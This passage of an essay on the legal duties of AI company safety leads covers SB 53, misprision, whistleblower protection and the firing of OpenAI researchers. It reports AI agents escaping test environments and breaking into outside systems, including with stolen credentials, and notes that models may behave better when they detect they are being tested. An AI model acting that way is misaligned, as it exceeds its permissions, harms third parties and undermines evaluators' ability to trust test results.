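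"The risk is low" is an opinion that METR largely shared, so none of this is an accusation of fraud. But the Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if it omits important facts about how the speaker reached it. If Tern told investors that its models were low-risk and concealed that its monitoring had failed most internal tests, it could not defend the statement simply by calling it an opinion.

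### A model that breaks in

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

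Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

A separate incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to find a piece of data in a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations.

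Suppose one of Tern's models breaks into a hospital's computers during a test, and Tern's safety lead deletes the logs and tells nobody. If a human employee had broken in on purpose, this could be misprision, because the safety lead would have actively concealed a felony. But the law on computer intrusion punishes "whoever" intentionally gains access without authorization, which covers people and companies but not models.

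Prosecutors would therefore have to find a felon among the humans. There are three main possibilities:

- An employee told the model to break in. The employee committed the crime and used the model as a tool, so there is a felony to conceal.
- Staff carelessly connected the model to the internet. Carelessness is not enough, because the crime requires someone to gain access intentionally.
- Staff discovered that the model was inside the hospital's system and let it continue. From then on, prosecutors could argue that the access was intentional.

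A prosecutor might also argue that the company committed the crime. US law can hold a company criminally liable for a crime by an employee or agent, but no court appears to have treated an AI model as an agent for this purpose. The prosecutor would also have to show that a person or the company intended the break-in. If nobody at Tern intended or knowingly permitted it, a misprision charge would probably fail.

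The safety lead could still be prosecuted for deleting the logs. If the FTC was already investigating Tern and the safety lead wanted to hide the incident from the agency, deleting them could be obstruction even though the break-in was not a felony. The federal law on destroying records could also apply if the safety lead was trying to impede a federal investigation that had not yet begun.

SB 53 partly covers cases in which no human has committed a felony. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and conduct that would be theft or extortion "if the conduct had been committed by a human". But the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies would have to report harm on that scale, and any loss of control that killed or injured someone, but usually not a break-in that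 only exposed some files.

California requires a report, even if nobody is hurt, when a model uses deception to defeat its developer's controls. The deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit it. Tern would therefore need to know whether the model had only followed bad instructions or had also misled Tern's monitors, and the safety lead is better placed than the CISO to find out.

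The SEC's rule may not cover the break-in either, because it defines a cybersecurity incident by the danger to the company's own systems and information. But if the hospital's lawsuit threatened to ruin Tern, investors would care, and general securities law would still forbid Tern from misleading them about it.

Companies also have to find such incidents before they can report them. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 test transcripts and identified three incidents. Anthropic had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August it found a fourth incident, which dated from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, examined the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other incidents as severe. The increase from three to four reflects the detection effect, because it came from a more thorough search rather than from more dangerous models.

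### Telling an outside evaluator too much

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) recounts that The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

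According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company did not explain what they had shared.

The researchers deny wrongdoing. Korbak said the reason given for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he had received no further details. Their letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. They also fear that news of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly.

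Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to protect information about its models, even from an evaluator it has hired, and still enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. The messages would help settle the matter, but neither side appears to have published them. How OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar information with METR would also be good evidence.

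Bot Mutiny reports that the researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies. They also made it public, which may have been the surest way to reach the committee after they lost their jobs but is a poor substitute for access to it while they were employed.

SB 53 protects disclosures by employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers, and protection also depends on whom they tell.

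| Recipient | Does SB 53 list it? |
|---|---|
| California's attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| Someone with authority over the employee | Yes |
| A colleague in risk work with authority to investigate or correct the problem | Yes |
| An outside evaluator, such as METR | No |
| A journalist | No |

Suppose a safety employee at Tern discovers that the company skipped its biological-weapons test. Tern lets staff send summaries to its outside evaluator, but the employee sends the full internal record. SB 53 does not list the evaluator as a protected recipient, even if the employee is right about the danger. Giving the evaluator a desk and a company computer would not make them Tern's employee. Other laws might protect the employee, but sending the record to the attorney general would be much safer.

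If the employee wrote to the attorney general on Monday and to the evaluator on Tuesday, and Tern fired the employee on Friday, the employee would first have to show that Monday's letter probably contributed to the dismissal. Tern would then have to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the employee for Tuesday's disclosure alone. A clear, consistently enforced policy would help Tern prove this.

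SB 53 also gives staff an indirect route to the board. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for warnings, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the warnings and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer or director accused in a warning does not receive it. The law does not give this right to CISOs at ordinary companies.

### Charges and lawsuits so far

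No security or safety lead at an AI company appears to have been criminally charged or personally sued over how they did the job. At least one chief executive has been sued. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

The absence of cases against safety leads is weak evidence that they will not face any. The posts are new, few people have held them, and SB 53 is less than a year old. Prosecutors can also use existing law to charge someone who lies to a federal agency.

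### Evidence that carries over

A safety lead who hides an incident from the FTC, or approves a claim they know to be false, is in much the same legal position as a CISO who does so, because the law on concealment and deceit does not depend on a person's title. For insurance, the question for both is whether the policy counts them as officers.

The argument about independence also applies to safety leads, perhaps more strongly. A CIO may lose money or a job if intruders break in, and so has some reason to pay for security even if they dislike it. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company, while a delayed release costs the company immediately. A head of research who supervises the safety lead therefore has a stronger reason than a CIO to accept the risk. This argument rests on incentives, and nobody has shown that changing whom a safety lead reports to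 makes models safer.

Boards may depend even more on a safety lead than on a CISO. A director who doubts the CISO can hire someone to attack the network and see whether they get in. Tests of a model are harder to trust, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that this may happen more often than the company believes.

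The statistics on breaches, by contrast, do not carry over. Studies of CISOs and other executives draw on thousands of company-years and still struggle to separate prevention from detection. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, and the harm that matters most may not have happened yet. Suppose that each of five companies has a 1% chance of a catastrophe every year. The chance that none of them has one in ten years is:

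0.99⁵⁰ = about 61%

If better safety leads halved the yearly risk, it would be:

0.995⁵⁰ = about 78%

A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be likely in either case, so it would be weak evidence of whether the safety leads had made a difference.

Smaller incidents are more frequent and could be a better measure. Researchers could compare how often models break out of tests, or how long companies take to notice, before and after the safety lead's position changes. They would have to account for how many transcripts each company searched and how many of its models had internet access. Otherwise, a company that searched 481 million transcripts could look more dangerous than one that searched none.
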